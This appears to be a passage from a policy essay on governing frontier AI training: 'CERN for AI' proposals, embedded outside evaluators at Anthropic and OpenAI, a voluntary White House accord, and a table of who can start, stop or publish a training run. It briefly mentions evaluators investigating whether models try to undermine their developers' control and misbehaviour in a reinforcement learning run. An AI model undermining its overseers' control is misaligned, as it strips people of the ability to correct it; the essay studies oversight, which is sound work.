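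### A "CERN for AI"

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would have several countries jointly fund a laboratory, modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. Most supporters would let companies and other laboratories keep training models, whereas MAGIC would have a monopoly. The name is also used for quite different projects. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. These would be computing centres for companies and researchers to use, without a joint research programme.

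A joint AI laboratory could work much as CERN does. CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the total, but each state has one vote in the governing council. Scientists propose experiments, expert committees review them, and the management approves them within the budget the council sets. An AI laboratory could treat training runs as experiments and add a safety review.

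A very large or risky run would probably need the members' consent as well. With 20 members and a two-thirds rule, 14 could approve a run and any seven could block it, even if those seven together paid very little. Weighting votes by how much each member contributed would avoid that, but a few rich countries would then control the laboratory.

The main criticism is that AI is too unlike particle physics. Countries share what they learn at CERN partly because they don't expect the results to have commercial or military uses. AI has both, so they would have reasons to keep their best AI researchers and data at home. Speed is also a problem. CERN's members approved its main collider in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008, while AI chips go out of date within a few years. CERN's yearly budget of well over a billion Swiss francs also wouldn't cover 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, which would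 cost $3 billion.

These objections are strong against a laboratory that tries to overtake OpenAI. They matter less for one that trains models like Apertus, studies safety and tests other developers' systems, because this work needs less money and produces results that countries are more willing to share.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Public laboratories would leave companies in charge of their own runs. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

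On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary. The government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe how they should test, and an auditor who finds a danger can report it but can't stop the run.

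Anthropic has since done more to carry out its promise, announcing on 15 October that METR had started work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's newer evaluators get less access and need the company's approval to publish.

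These terms took some negotiating. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people Reuters interviewed for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would discourage staff from speaking freely to them.

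Redactions can hide what a reader needs to know, as they did in METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. That report came from an earlier, separate arrangement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially harmful and could have helped others go faster. The second reason is serious, but outsiders can't tell which reason explains which redaction.

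OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, and their access is much narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's staff will have six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which is closer to contract work than to an audit.

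In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. None of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, all closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, also see the terms as a retreat. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

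The assessors also can't read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and those at Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Standards don't exist yet, but Anthropic had already given METR much broader access a month earlier.

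Another problem is who pays the evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should do this job.

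Even complete access wouldn't guarantee a reliable verdict. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports their warning that these agents had far worse judgment than human researchers.

As announced, none of these arrangements lets an evaluator halt a run. Evaluators learn what happens during training, but the company keeps all five powers. Publicity can still have some effect, particularly on a company about to sell shares, and a report can give the authorities grounds to act. A court, unlike an evaluator, can issue orders that a company has to obey. In the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general sued it over about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack,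 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Alternatives away from the frontier

Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen looked for arrangements of all these kinds in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published in October 2026 by the Decentralization Research Center. They drew on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and reached four findings:

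- AI development doesn't have to end in concentration.
- The alternatives don't depend on matching the frontier.
- Chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working alternatives exist everywhere else.
- Most of these alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

The interviews were with people who build or study the alternatives, who are likely to be more hopeful than most. But the finding about chips and frontier training isn't what they would like to be true, which makes it more credible, and Apertus and Covenant-72B are both consistent with it. Whether the alternatives need to match the frontier depends on what they are used for. A town can use a model two years behind the frontier for translation, but a hospital may need a newer one to defend its network against attackers who use the newest models.

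### One run under four arrangements

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 1.6 times as large as the one for Apertus and 21 times as large as the one for Covenant-72B. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 3,200 chips could finish it in 90 days. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost around $14 million. A company, a government or a group of universities could afford that, so the cost of a run this size doesn't determine who has to control it.

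The table covers a national authority that trains the model itself and a consortium that resembles a small CERN. The last column lists the approvals that a rule on human direction could require under any of the four arrangements.

| Power | Company | National authority | Public consortium | Open network | Where people must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the run | Executives | The head of the agency, within a public budget | Members, after a scientific and safety review | Whoever writes the software and attracts enough machines | The run's size, purpose and safety plan |
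| Choose the data | Its researchers, usually in private | Agency staff and contractors | A scientific committee, under published rules | The coordinators, unless contributors have a vote | The data rules and any major change during the run |
| Hold the weights | The company | The agency | The computing centre, then everyone if members publish them | Every contributor, or nobody in full if the network splits the model | Each transfer outside the secure site, and publication |
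| Stop the run | Staff on duty or executives | The agency or its minister | The computing centre at once, or members by vote | The coordinators, as long as the run depends on them | Restarting, but not stopping |
| Grant access | The company | The government | Members, under agreed terms | Anyone with a copy, or owners who issue credentials | The first release and any removal of safeguards |

Stopping a run should need fewer approvals than any other decision because a mistaken stop usually only delays the work. If a consortium's members took three days to arrange a vote, the run would complete another 3% of its training before they decided. It would be better if the computing centre's staff could stop the run on their own judgment and the members then voted on whether to resume. A company could likewise let any engineer on duty stop a run and require people from outside the project to approve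 the restart.

Publishing the weights needs the most careful approval, since nobody can reverse it. In a network like Covenant's, any contributor could leak the weights during training, so whoever approves the run would have to assume from the start that the model will become public.
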